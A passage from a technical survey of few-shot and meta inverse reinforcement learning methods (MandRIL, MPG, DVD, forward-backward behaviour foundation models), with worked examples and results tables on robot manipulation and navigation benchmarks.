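The inner step raises the reward where the demonstrator went more often than the computed policy would, and lowers it where the demonstrator went less often. The held-out demonstrations keep θ from becoming a starting point that only helps memorise individual paths. Holding out demonstrations this way requires them to be grouped by task, which PEMIRL does not need.

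### Differentiating through the inner step

Step 5 needs to know how the held-out loss changes with θ, although that loss depends on θ only through θ′. With one weight, the chain rule gives

dL_held(θ′)/dθ = (1 − α L″_adapt(θ)) · L′_held(θ′)

If the loss is (θ − 4)² for both sets, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so moving the starting point by 1 moves the adapted weight by 0.5. At θ = 0, the adapted weight is 2, where the slope of the loss is −4. The gradient with respect to the starting point is then 0.5 × (−4) = −2, so training increases θ.

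In IRL, the second derivative L″ has two parts. The first arises because the reward network can be nonlinear in its weights θ. The second arises because changing the reward changes how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Xu and colleagues write this second part as a diagonal matrix, which includes only the effect of each pair's reward on visits to that same pair. But raising the reward for one pair also draws visits away from others, so their formula is an approximation.

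### The starting point as a prior

Minimising (θ − 4)² + (θ − θ₀)², where θ₀ is the starting weight, gives θ = (4 + θ₀)/2, which is 3.5 for θ₀ = 3 and 2 for θ₀ = 0. One gradient step produces the same values. In this example, the step therefore gives the most probable weight under a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀, which acts much like the penalty that Gleave and Habryka add explicitly. Starting from 0, a second step reaches 3, which corresponds to a penalty one third as strong, so taking more steps weakens the prior.

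The equivalence is exact only when the loss is quadratic. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation and say the adapted weights are unlikely to be the most probable ones. Adaptation also produces a single reward, with no measure of its uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues found that taking up to 20 gradient steps on a new task kept improving the reward, even when meta-training had used only one. Gradient-based methods are therefore not limited to the one-step adaptation that *Generalize and Guide* describes. In the quadratic example, 20 steps would remove almost all influence of the starting point. But a neural network can have many solutions that fit the demonstrations, so its starting point can still affect which one it reaches.

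### Known and enumerable dynamics

To compute the exact gradient, MandRIL needs a list of all the states and the probability of every transition between them in steps 2 and 4, and it solves for a new policy after each change to the reward. This is feasible in a grid with 400 cells. For the mug, even if the state included only the positions of the mug and the hand on the table, a grid with 100 values per coordinate would have 100 million cells. The algorithm would also need a model of how the mug slides.

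*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need a list of states. The method trains a policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as soft actor-critic, runs it, and compares the reward gradient along its trajectory with the gradient along the demonstration. The inner loop also pulls each task's weights towards a prior learned through meta-training. But the method has to find a new policy for every inner step of every task in the batch, which can be slow when each policy needs many simulated episodes.

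### SpriteWorld

In SpriteWorld, the navigation game described earlier, Xu and colleagues rearranged the objects after the demonstrations. Each task had a goal and two obstacles drawn from a set of 100 StarCraft characters and buildings. The penalty was 8 for entering an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt, and the network had to infer these preferences from an 80 by 80 pixel image.

After meta-training on 1,000 tasks, MandRIL outperformed learning from scratch, which caught up at about 20 demonstrations. It kept this advantage on tests with characters and buildings that had not appeared in meta-training, so it had not just memorized familiar objects. Although MandRIL needed few demonstrations of a new task, it had very good information about the meta-training tasks. For efficiency, Xu and colleagues stored the expert's policy and visit frequencies for each of them, computed from the true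 costs.

Pre-training one reward on all tasks and then fine-tuning it did worse than starting from random weights. This is probably because an object can be the goal in one task and an obstacle in another, so a reward averaged over both tasks fits neither. Pre-training on a single task was about as good as a random start. The benefit therefore came from training the weights to adapt, not just from using other tasks' data.

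### SUNCG

The other test took place in simulated homes built from the SUNCG dataset. In navigation tasks the agent had to reach an object or a room, and in pick-and-place tasks it also had to carry an object to another location. The reward network received a panoramic view in which each pixel was labelled with one of 61 object classes. Meta-training used 1,004 tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes on held-out tasks, given five demonstrations per task.

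| Method | Pick-and-place, familiar houses | Navigation, familiar houses | Pick-and-place, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL, pre-trained on all tasks | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

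MandRIL's starting reward is poor on its own, and most of its performance comes from adapting to the five demonstrations. In pick-and-place, it beats learning from scratch by about ten percentage points in familiar houses and eight in new ones. Its advantage in navigation is much smaller. The 2.8-point gain in familiar houses is only about three more successful tasks out of roughly 120. The results are averages over three runs, and the paper's table doesn't report the spread, so the navigation gains could be noise.

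The paper also reports overall success rates, but MandRIL's are inconsistent with its results for each task type. The other methods' overall rates imply that about half of the tasks in familiar houses were navigation. With that mix, MandRIL's overall rate would be about 72%, not the reported 77.3%.

Learning from scratch is a stronger baseline than five demonstrations might suggest, because the maximum-entropy calculation covers every state and the network therefore processes every view in the house, about 2,258 on average. These views help it learn useful visual features even for places no demonstrator visited. Both methods therefore benefit from knowing the dynamics, and the comparison isolates the value of the learned starting point quite well.

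### Adaptation compared with conditioning on demonstrations

In SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues also tested two models that take the demonstrations as input, as context-based methods do. One received a map of the visited cells as an extra image channel. The other used a recurrent network to process the image and the sequence of visited positions. Both did well in the layout where the demonstrations took place, but generally did badly after the objects moved. The recurrent model's policy scored more than 60 points below the best possible, in a game where the penalty for entering an obstacle is 8. Learning from scratch worked better than either model.

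This counts against embeddings, but neither model had an information term like PEMIRL's, and Yu and colleagues' reward failed without one. The missing term may not be the main problem, though, because both models used the demonstrations to adapt to new tasks in the original layout. They seem to have tied the reward to positions instead of objects.

The map of visited cells makes that mistake easy because the network can give those cells a high reward. The map can also hold far more detail about the path than a z with three numbers. If the image showed only the new layout, the model could not identify the object at the end of the demonstrated path. A fairer test would encode the path together with the original image, compress both into a small z, and train the reward network on layouts where the objects had moved.

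Still, adapting the weights should work better on unfamiliar tasks. With a fixed reward network and a z of three numbers, the method can only represent a three-dimensional family of rewards, however many demonstrations it gets. Gradient steps can change every weight, so the method may still learn a suitable reward from a poor starting point, though more slowly. But it can also overfit if it takes too many steps on too few demonstrations.

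Later work does not appear to settle which approach is better. Yu and colleagues did not compare PEMIRL with MandRIL, which could not have handled their continuous tasks without a grid and a model of the dynamics. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on context-based methods because they can use off-policy data, a practical advantage that doesn't show their inferred rewards are more accurate. A direct test would need tasks small enough for MandRIL, such as SpriteWorld, and the same grouped demonstrations for both methods.

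## Learning a new task's reward without access to the other tasks' environments

MandRIL needs a model of every training task's dynamics, and PEMIRL and SMILe have to run a policy in every training task. Often only recorded demonstrations of those tasks are available. *Generalize and Guide*, by Liu and Zhang, gives the example of robots cleaning rooms with many different furniture layouts. The demonstrations may still exist, but recreating the rooms is difficult.

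Adversarial methods need these environments because the discriminator also learns from wrong behaviour, which comes from running the policy in them. Recordings of other tasks can provide wrong behaviour instead. Pushing a mug to the right corner is wrong if the demonstrator wanted it on the left, so a recording of that push can serve as a negative example. A classifier can therefore learn from recordings alone to estimate the probability that a demonstration and a candidate behaviour belong to the same task. For a new task, this probability becomes the reward. Unlike PEMIRL, this approach requires the recordings to be grouped by task.

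If half of the training pairs match, the best output for a candidate x is

D(x) = p_same(x) / (p_same(x) + p_other(x))

where p_same and p_other are how often x occurs in recordings of the demonstrated task and of the other tasks. Suppose the mug is in the left corner in 30% of the recorded steps of the left-corner task and 1% of the other tasks' steps. The classifier should then output 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. If the arm is reaching for the mug in 20% of the steps in both groups, the output should be 0.5. But a mug on the floor appears in no recording, so both frequencies are zero and the training data don't determine the output at all.

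### Few-shot goal classifiers

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that learns a new goal from five images of the finished task, such as a fork to the right of a plate. Like MandRIL, it builds on MAML, so a gradient step adapts the shared weights to the new task. That step uses only successes, and a classifier trained only on successes could output 1 for every image. Meta-training prevents this by testing the adapted classifier on both successes and failures. The method uses an ordinary classification loss with no partition function, so it doesn't require known dynamics.

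The training images for arranging objects with a real robot arm covered 122 tasks, with about 25 successes and 45 failures per task. Xie and colleagues placed the arm at random in every image so that the classifier would learn to ignore it.

They also trained policies on the inferred rewards in two simulated settings. In a 3D navigation game, the agent reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials, compared with 44.0% for a reward based on distance between autoencoder features and 33.0% for one based on distance between pixels. The target objects had all appeared in meta-training, though in other combinations. In the other setting, the agent bent a rope into 30 new shapes with a median error of 0.27, compared with 0.54 for pixel distance and 0.16 for a reward computed from the rope's true position.

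In most of the rope tasks that went badly, reinforcement learning had maximised the classifier's output, so the policy was exploiting the classifier's errors, even though Xie and colleagues had made the reward conservative by setting it to zero whenever the output fell below a threshold. They suggested retraining the classifier on such failures as future work.

### Comparing videos of people and robots

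*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) compares whole videos instead of final images. Its Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) uses a pretrained video encoder with fixed weights and a small network that takes two encoded videos and outputs the probability that they show the same task. Each training example has two videos of one task and a third of a different task. Each video is a robot video with probability one half, so the network often has to match a robot with a person. The human videos came from a public collection of about 220,000 clips of people handling objects, and the robot videos came from 120 demonstrations of each of three tasks.

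At test time, a person shows the new task in one video. The robot plans its actions instead of training a policy. It samples many action sequences, predicts a video of what each would lead to, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video DVD scores as most similar to the person's.

Chen and colleagues tested DVD on three simulated tasks that were absent from its training data. The average success rate was 32.7% with robot videos alone, compared with 20.4% for random actions. Adding human videos of three tasks raised it to 41.9%, and using nine tasks raised it to 55.1%, but with twelve it was only 46.0%. The largest gain from the nine human tasks was in turning a faucet, where success rose from 1.0% to 52.7%, while success at closing a drawer fell slightly.

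In a new kitchen scene, a real robot using the version of DVD with six human tasks closed a door in 13 of 20 trials and moved a tissue box in an untrained direction in 14 of 20. Without human videos, it succeeded in at most 8 of 20 trials on either task. The versions with nine and twelve human tasks succeeded in only 9 to 11 of 20, so with so few trials, the six-task version's higher success rate may be partly due to chance. Chen and colleagues note that they tested only tasks that do not need fine manipulation.

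### MPG's discriminator

Liu and Zhang's method, Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG), applies the idea behind DVD to single steps and keeps training the classifier while the policy learns. It needs a few demonstrations of the new task, many demonstrations of related tasks by the same robot, and access to only the new task's environment.

A recurrent network encodes the demonstration, and a separate encoder encodes a state-action pair. Two more layers combine the results and output d(s,a), the probability that the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. Training uses three kinds of pairing.

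| Demonstration | State-action pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mug to the left corner | From a demonstration of the same task | Expert |
| Mug to the left corner | From a demonstration of the right-corner task | Not expert |
| Any task | From the current policy in the new task's environment | Not expert |

The recurrent network's output acts as a task embedding. MPG's labels discourage this embedding from collapsing, even without an information term like PEMIRL's. The same push to the right is a positive example when paired with one demonstration and a negative example when paired with another, so a classifier that ignored the demonstration could not tell the two examples apart.

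The policy's own steps provide negative examples that the recordings lack. If the policy knocks the mug onto the floor, that state becomes a negative example in the next update. But the policy's good steps also get the negative label, so d becomes less informative as the policy approaches the expert. The same happens in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

### Estimating the way back

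Once the mug is off course, the discriminator may give every step the same low score, and then the policy can't learn which direction leads back. MPG adds a proximity function p(s), which estimates the number of steps from s to a state the expert visited. Despite the name, a high value means the expert's states are far away.

The algorithm makes p as large as possible on the states that the policy has visited, under two constraints. At the expert's states p must be zero, and for every recorded step from s to s′,

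p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ

where ζ is the cost of one step. Suppose the policy has recorded two routes from s to an expert state, one with three steps and one with five. Adding up the constraints along each route gives p(s) ≤ 3ζ and p(s) ≤ 5ζ, so the largest allowed value is 3ζ, the cost of the shorter route. If no recorded route leads back, only the upper limit of 1 applies. In practice the algorithm penalises violations instead of forbidding them, so the learned values are approximate.

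States where d exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 also count as expert states. This extends a handful of demonstrations with knowledge from the other tasks, but an error in the discriminator could then lead the policy to the wrong states.

The full reward is

R(s,a,s′) = d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

Liu and Zhang set λ to 100 and ζ to 0.001, so a step towards the expert's states adds 0.1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 0.1. In the example below, the mug starts two steps off course and the discriminator outputs 0.1 whatever the arm does.

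| Route | Step | d | p before | p after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back on course | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Back on course | 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Further away | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Further away | 2 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 |

The discriminator alone would give both routes a total of 0.2, but the full reward gives 0.4 for returning and 0 for drifting away. If a push sent the mug onto the floor and p jumped from 0.002 to 1, the reward for that push would be 0.1 − 99.8 = −99.7. A trained network is unlikely to produce such a sharp jump. Still, Liu and Zhang suggest that heavier penalties for such mistakes help MPG stack blocks, where it is hard to recover from dropping one.

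The proximity term has the form of reward shaping, with the potential −λp and no discounting. If the function p stayed fixed, the terms would add up to λ times the difference between the first and last values of p. Unlike ordinary shaping, where the final potential is zero, the proximity term rewards the policy for finishing close to the expert's states.

### Results on nine tasks

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, block stacking and seven manipulation tasks from FactorWorld, a simulated benchmark that varies the positions of the object, table and arm and adds distracting objects. Each new task had 2 to 25 demonstrations, and each of the other tasks had 200. There were three other tasks for the maze, three for stacking and ten for FactorWorld.

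The baselines include three forms of behavioural cloning. Plain cloning uses only the new task's demonstrations, while the demonstration-conditioned and transformer versions also learn from the other tasks. GAIL treats the other tasks' demonstrations as negative examples. Multi-task adversarial IRL (MT-AIRL) has the same discriminator network as MPG but no proximity function. GoalPro rewards progress along the demonstrated trajectories, and SQIL gives a reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for all others. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

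| Method | Maze | Stacking blocks | Opening a drawer | Locking a door | Unlocking a door | Sliding a plate | Opening a door | Pulling a lever | Pressing a button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the task | 2 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 10 | – |
| MPG | 94.1 | 61.6 | 94.1 | 57.6 | 78.6 | 63.9 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 81.2 |
| Demonstration-conditioned cloning | 15.4 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 28.9 | 47.4 | 34.7 | 69.0 | 40.7 |
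| Plain cloning | 53.6 | 22.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 | 28.7 | 30.5 | 49.3 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| GAIL | 53.2 | 25.9 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 43.9 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 22.2 | 35.9 |
| Transformer cloning | 21.5 | 5.1 | 66.4 | 35.9 | 44.6 | 33.7 | 25.7 | 8.6 | 51.3 | 32.5 |
| MT-AIRL | 42.9 | 9.1 | 25.3 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 23.4 | 26.1 |
| GoalPro | 96.0 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 27.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
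| DVD | 31.7 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 14.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| SQIL | 51.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 3.7 | 14.8 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| PEMIRL | 15.4 | 0.7 | 34.2 | 15.4 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 11.0 |

MPG has the highest average on every task except the maze, where GoalPro does about as well. It leads the best baseline for each task by an average of 24.7 percentage points. Some of these leads are uncertain. For locking a door, the 95% confidence interval around MPG's 57.6% extends almost 32 points either way, so its lead of under six points over demonstration-conditioned cloning could easily be due to chance. The results for opening a drawer and a door are much clearer.

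### What the two reward terms contribute

In ablations on five of the tasks, the full reward worked better than either the discriminator or the proximity function alone. When Liu and Zhang removed the other tasks' demonstrations, performance in most environments fell to about the level of the proximity function alone. The discriminator therefore helps mainly because of what it learns from other tasks.

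They also added the proximity function to GAIL, without any data from other tasks. This helped on three of five tasks, by up to 20% on sliding a plate. But on the FactorWorld tasks it needed 200 demonstrations to help consistently, which suggests that distances to the expert's states are of little use until the algorithm has enough of those states.

More demonstrations of the new task generally helped, up to a point. Success at locking a door rose as demonstrations increased from 5 to 25, while five were enough for about 80% success at pressing a button behind a wall. The number of other tasks mattered less. Going from two to four other tasks improved block stacking, but going from four to eight did not, and going from 5 to 18 made almost no difference for pulling a lever.

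With few demonstrations of the new task, MPG averaged 74% on five tasks, while plain cloning, SQIL and GAIL together averaged 32%, as calculated from the table. With 200 demonstrations, the averages on the same tasks were 85% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 42 points to 15, though SQIL had an easier version of the tasks in the 200-demonstration test. Liu and Zhang write that MPG no longer has a clear advantage with 200 demonstrations, so its benefit comes mostly from making up for scarce demonstrations.

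### How fair the comparison is

PEMIRL's 11.0% is poor evidence about the rewards it can infer. It had to train one policy for all the tasks within a fixed budget, while MPG trained only on the new one. MPG's learning curves end after at most 12 million steps, whereas Yu and colleagues used about 32 million to meta-train PEMIRL in their maze. They also used 100 training tasks, compared with three or ten other tasks here. PEMIRL assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, but the FactorWorld tasks do not. It was also the only method whose policy did not start from behavioural cloning, because its policy needs a z that cloning cannot provide.

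MPG's advantage over PEMIRL could also shrink with many new tasks, because MPG must retrain a discriminator, a proximity function and a policy for each one.

No earlier method was designed for this setting, so Liu and Zhang adapted the other baselines too. Their version of DVD takes state-action pairs instead of videos, and it uses neither the pretrained video encoder nor the human videos. It supplies rewards for reinforcement learning instead of scores for a planner. The 14.6% is therefore the result for a frozen same-task classifier used as a reward, not for Chen and colleagues' original system.

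### Why the policy exploited the frozen reward

Liu and Zhang trained their version of DVD for 200 gradient steps on the demonstrations, froze it, and then trained a policy on its output. They attribute its poor results to the policy exploiting the reward. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.90 for a mug in the left corner and, by accident, 0.95 for a gripper jammed against the edge of the table. No demonstration shows a jammed gripper, so nothing in training corrected the 0.95. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest score, and once the policy finds the jammed gripper, a frozen classifier will reward that behavior for the rest of training. If the classifier keeps learning, the steps with the jammed gripper become negative examples, their score drops, and the policy has to find something else.

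Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had already warned that an agent can exploit a classifier trained on successful outcomes in this way. To prevent this, they alternated between training the policy and retraining the classifier on the policy's latest behaviour.

The results table fits this explanation. DVD's policy started from behavioural cloning but did worse than plain cloning on all nine tasks, so training on the frozen reward probably harmed it. MT-AIRL, which updates a discriminator of the same design during training, beat DVD on every task. But its average of 26.1% is below plain cloning's 37.2%, so updating the classifier does not fully explain MPG's success. The proximity function probably explains much of the rest.

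Updating the reward protects only the policy that trains alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, then trained new policies from scratch on the frozen rewards. On the half-cheetah, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new ones worse. They suggest that the comparisons then came mostly from good behaviour, so the reward was unreliable for the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with. In a small two-room environment, the reward network gave falsely high values in the room the original policy rarely visited. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

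A learned reward can also fit its training data closely and still be wrong in unfamiliar states. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions in simple grid worlds. One network matched the true reward on those transitions, but in a changed environment its predictions would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

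MPG has the same limitation. Liu and Zhang state that its reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, because they trained the reward together with the original policy. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method learns a policy and not really a reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded something similar about the methods behind SMILe. A robot with MPG's policy can do the new task in the environment where it practised, but if the barrier in the maze moved, the discriminator and proximity function would need more training in the changed maze too.

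However, a frozen reward does not always fail. Yu and colleagues trained new policies on PEMIRL's frozen reward, even in the maze with the moved barrier. The fixed form of PEMIRL's discriminator probably helped. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports that new policies trained on frozen rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, though, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the original had during reward learning.

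## Computing the task vector from pretrained successor representations

PEMIRL trains a new policy for millions of steps on each inferred reward, and MPG retrains three networks for each new task. A behaviour foundation model, by contrast, does nearly all its training before anyone specifies a task. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines it as an agent trained without rewards on a general dataset so that it can approximate the best policy for any reward given later. The models described here compute a task vector z from a demonstration by averaging pretrained features of the states it visits. They don't need a network trained to interpret demonstrations, and they already have a policy for the resulting z.

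The pretraining data are records of states, actions and next states from one environment, with no tasks or expert demonstrations. They can be collected by, for example, an algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states. In this design, tasks therefore share knowledge of where actions lead, but not of which rewards are common. PEMIRL, by contrast, could learn from a hundred earlier pushing demonstrations that the goal is usually a single point.

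### Counting future visits

The successor measure is the expected discounted time that an agent spends in a set of states X after taking action a in state s and then following policy π:

M^π(s,a,X) = ∑ₜ γᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ ∈ X | s, a, π), with t starting at 0

In the earlier corridor with cells A, B and C, let γ = 0.9 and let the policy move right until it reaches C, then stay there. Starting from A, the agent is at B after one step, which gives B a discounted visit count of 1. It is at C from then on, which gives C a count of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If each step at C gives a reward of 1, the expected return of moving right at A is 9. If being at B also gives a reward of −2, the return is 7. The visit counts are the same in both cases, so a new reward requires only a new weighted sum of them.

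One successor measure covers every reward but only one policy, and a new reward usually needs a new policy. The forward-backward (FB) framework, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learns a whole family of policies π_z and approximates all their successor measures with two networks:

M^π_z(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the pretraining data. The forward network F summarises where policy π_z goes after action a in state s, and the backward network B describes s′ as a destination. Both output d numbers. Multiplying by the reward and summing over all s′ gives the expected return:

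Q(s,a) ≈ ∑ r(s′) F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) = F(s,a,z)·E_ρ[B(s)r(s)]

The last factor is the only part that depends on the reward, and FB uses it as the task vector:

z = E_ρ[B(s)r(s)]

The policy π_z picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z, which is the expected return under r. If the factorisation were exact, π_z would be optimal for r.

Pretraining draws many values of z at random. For each recorded step, it adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits from (s,a) match the visit to the next state plus γ times the predicted visits from there. It also updates π_z to maximise F(s,a,z)·z. For continuous motor commands, another network learns to output the best action.

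### The reward behind a task vector

Every z also implies a reward, which Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-BFM*, write as

r_z(s) = φ(s)·z, where φ(s) = (E_ρ[B(s)B(s)ᵀ])⁻¹ B(s)

The reward r_z has the linear form from the comparison of reward networks, and its features are the entries of B, which pretraining has learned from the dynamics. The matrix inverse makes r_z an ordinary least-squares fit, the weighted sum of these features that is closest to r on the pretraining data. If r is itself a weighted sum of these features, r_z equals r.

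An earlier method, ΨΦ-learning (Filos and colleagues, 2021), linked demonstrations to linear task vectors. It assumes that several demonstrators with different aims share features φ, and that each has a preference vector over them. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of φ, so the dot product of ψ and the preference vector is the expected return. ΨΦ-learning fits ψ and the preference vectors to the demonstrated actions, and obtains φ from the difference ψ(s,a) − γψ(s′,a′) between successive steps. It learns its features from demonstrations, whereas FB can learn them from exploration before any demonstrations are available.

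### From a demonstration to a vector

The rule for z needs a reward, and a demonstration has none. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, solve this by rewarding the states that the expert visits unusually often. If ρ_e(s) is how common a state is in the demonstrations, the reward is ρ_e(s)/ρ(s). In the formula for z, ρ cancels:

z = E_ρ[B(s) ρ_e(s)/ρ(s)] = E_ρₑ[B(s)]

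The task vector is the average of B over the visited states. With several demonstrations, each one counts equally, whatever its length.

Suppose B is (1, 0) when the mug is on the left half of the tabletop and (0, 1) when it is on the right. A demonstration with the features (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives z = (0.67, 0.33). The reward this implies for a new state depends on how often the mug was on each side during pretraining, so B(s)·z alone is not enough to compute it. The last row of the table is a rare state with the mug near the middle, for which the network outputs features halfway between those of the two sides.

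| B(s) of the new state | B(s)·z | Reward if 20% of pretraining was on the left | Reward if 80% was on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.88 | 1.25 |

In the last column, the right side gets the higher reward, although the demonstrator kept the mug on the left for two of the three steps. The mug was on the left even more often during exploration, so the demonstration looks like a slight preference for the right. The same demonstration can therefore imply opposite rewards for two models that explored differently. Ranking the sides by B(s)·z gives the same order as the implied reward if both sides were equally common during exploration. More generally, B(s)·z equals the implied reward if E_ρ[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, which FB training encourages but does not guarantee.

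Pirotta and colleagues also use the bounded reward ρ_e/(ρ + ρ_e), which leads to

z = C(C + E_ρₑ[BBᵀ])⁻¹ E_ρₑ[B], where C = E_ρ[BBᵀ]

With 20% of the pretraining data on the left, this reward is 0.77 on the left and 0.29 on the right. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of expert and exploration states would output the same values, but FB computes them with a formula. The unbounded ratio can become very large for states that exploration rarely reached, while this reward never exceeds 1.

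Both rules ignore the actions and the order of the steps. This did not cause problems for Pirotta and colleagues, because their states include velocities, which show the direction the agent is moving. For other environments, they suggest training B on pairs of successive states. Like any point estimate, the average also gives no measure of uncertainty.

The ratio also rewards every state on the way to the goal. If the arm spends 30 of 50 steps reaching for the mug, those states make up 60% of the average. A trained encoder could learn to give these steps less weight, but here their reward is reduced only if the exploration data contains a lot of reaching.

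### Other rules for choosing z

The pretrained networks allow several other ways to infer z. Some use gradient descent on the 50 or 100 numbers in z, starting from the average, and keep the networks fixed. The cloning rule picks the z whose policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability, so it is the only one that needs recorded actions. Feature matching finds a policy whose expected discounted sum of B equals the sum along the rest of the demonstration. Distribution matching compares the visits directly. The Bellman rule checks one step at a time whether the visits predicted for π_z are consistent with the expert's move. At every step, the goal rule sets z to B of the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration.

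Pirotta and colleagues tested these rules on 21 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot. They pretrained ten models for each environment on exploration data. The table shows the average return as a percentage of the expert's and the time needed to produce a policy from one demonstration. The last two rows show methods that train a new policy for each task. TD3-IL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the exploration data, then trains offline on both.

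| Method | Time | Score, 1 demonstration | Score, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of B | under 5 s | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Bounded reward | under 5 s | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Cloning rule | 1 min | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| Bellman rule | 4 min | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| Feature matching | 3 min | 50.9 | 56.5 |
| Distribution matching | 3 min | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| Goal rule | under 5 s | 76.6 | – |
| TD3-IL | 7 h 3 min | 70.0 | 72.2 |
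| Plain behavioural cloning | 3 h 14 min | 30.9 | 76.0 |

Averaging B does about as well as TD3-IL, so its main benefit is speed. It takes a tiny fraction of the time, not counting pretraining. Pirotta and colleagues also chose the pretraining settings based on the models' performance on these same tasks with the true rewards, so the tasks are not a fully independent test.

With a hundred demonstrations, the method's average barely improves, whereas plain behavior cloning rises from 30.9% to 76.0%. Pirotta and colleagues attribute this to errors in the pretrained model, which better estimates of z cannot fix. They acknowledge that the method may fall short of the best performance even with unlimited demonstrations, and suggest larger models, better data or fine-tuning.

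The goal rule scores best with one demonstration, but it cannot combine several demonstrations or produce a policy for use elsewhere, because it tracks the demonstration instead of inferring one reward. Tracking also makes it suitable for sequences that no fixed state reward describes. When the walker had to copy random sequences of ten yoga poses, the goal rule scored 49.5%, about the same as a policy pretrained specifically to reach goals (50.8%).

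### What the average captures

The overall scores hide large differences between tasks, as these returns from one demonstration show.

| Task | Expert | Average of B | Goal rule | TD3-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, reach the bottom left room | 813.4 | 817.4 | 799.7 | 830.5 |
| Maze, same room by the long route | 666.4 | −77.3 | 543.9 | −11.1 |
| Four-legged robot, stand | 971.6 | 971.1 | 949.8 | 855.1 |
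| Walker, walk | 978.7 | 836.3 | 820.3 | 736.0 |
| Walker, run | 845.7 | 281.2 | 275.4 | 293.4 |
| Half-cheetah, run | 910.9 | 303.4 | 301.4 | 214.1 |

In the maze, the policy from the average matches the expert when only the destination counts, but fails when the task penalises the wrong direction of travel. The z computed by averaging probably described the room well enough but the route too poorly. In a separate maze example, Pirotta and colleagues show that the policy from the average reaches the goal by a different path from the expert's. The bounded reward did better on the long route, at 347.7, so how the states are weighted matters as well as the loss of their order.

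On the running tasks, all three methods reach only a quarter to a third of the expert's return with the half-cheetah and about a third with the walker. The averaging is unlikely to be the main cause, because TD3-IL trains a new policy for the task and does not use B. The exploration data may contain too little fast running.

Pirotta and colleagues also changed where the demonstrations started. The walking and running demonstrations began with the robot already in motion, and the maze demonstrations began in a different room. At test time the robot started in its usual random position, which could be lying on the floor. The average of B kept 96% of its earlier score, while plain cloning kept 48%. The demonstrations no longer showed how to get up, but the pretrained policies had learned from exploration how to reach a walking position. This is good evidence that the vector can specify a task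 beyond the recorded path. However, all these tests evaluated the pretrained policies, not new ones trained on r_z.

### Rewards for a humanoid robot

Han and colleagues use the same rule on a humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, that carries, pushes and kicks boxes. Their model, I-BFM, adds the box's position and its contact with the hands to the state, so that rewards can depend on them. For carrying, they write separate rewards for stages such as lifting, transporting and lowering the box. They compute a vector z for each reward by averaging B(s)r(s) over stored experience, and the controller switches between these vectors according to distance, contact and progress.

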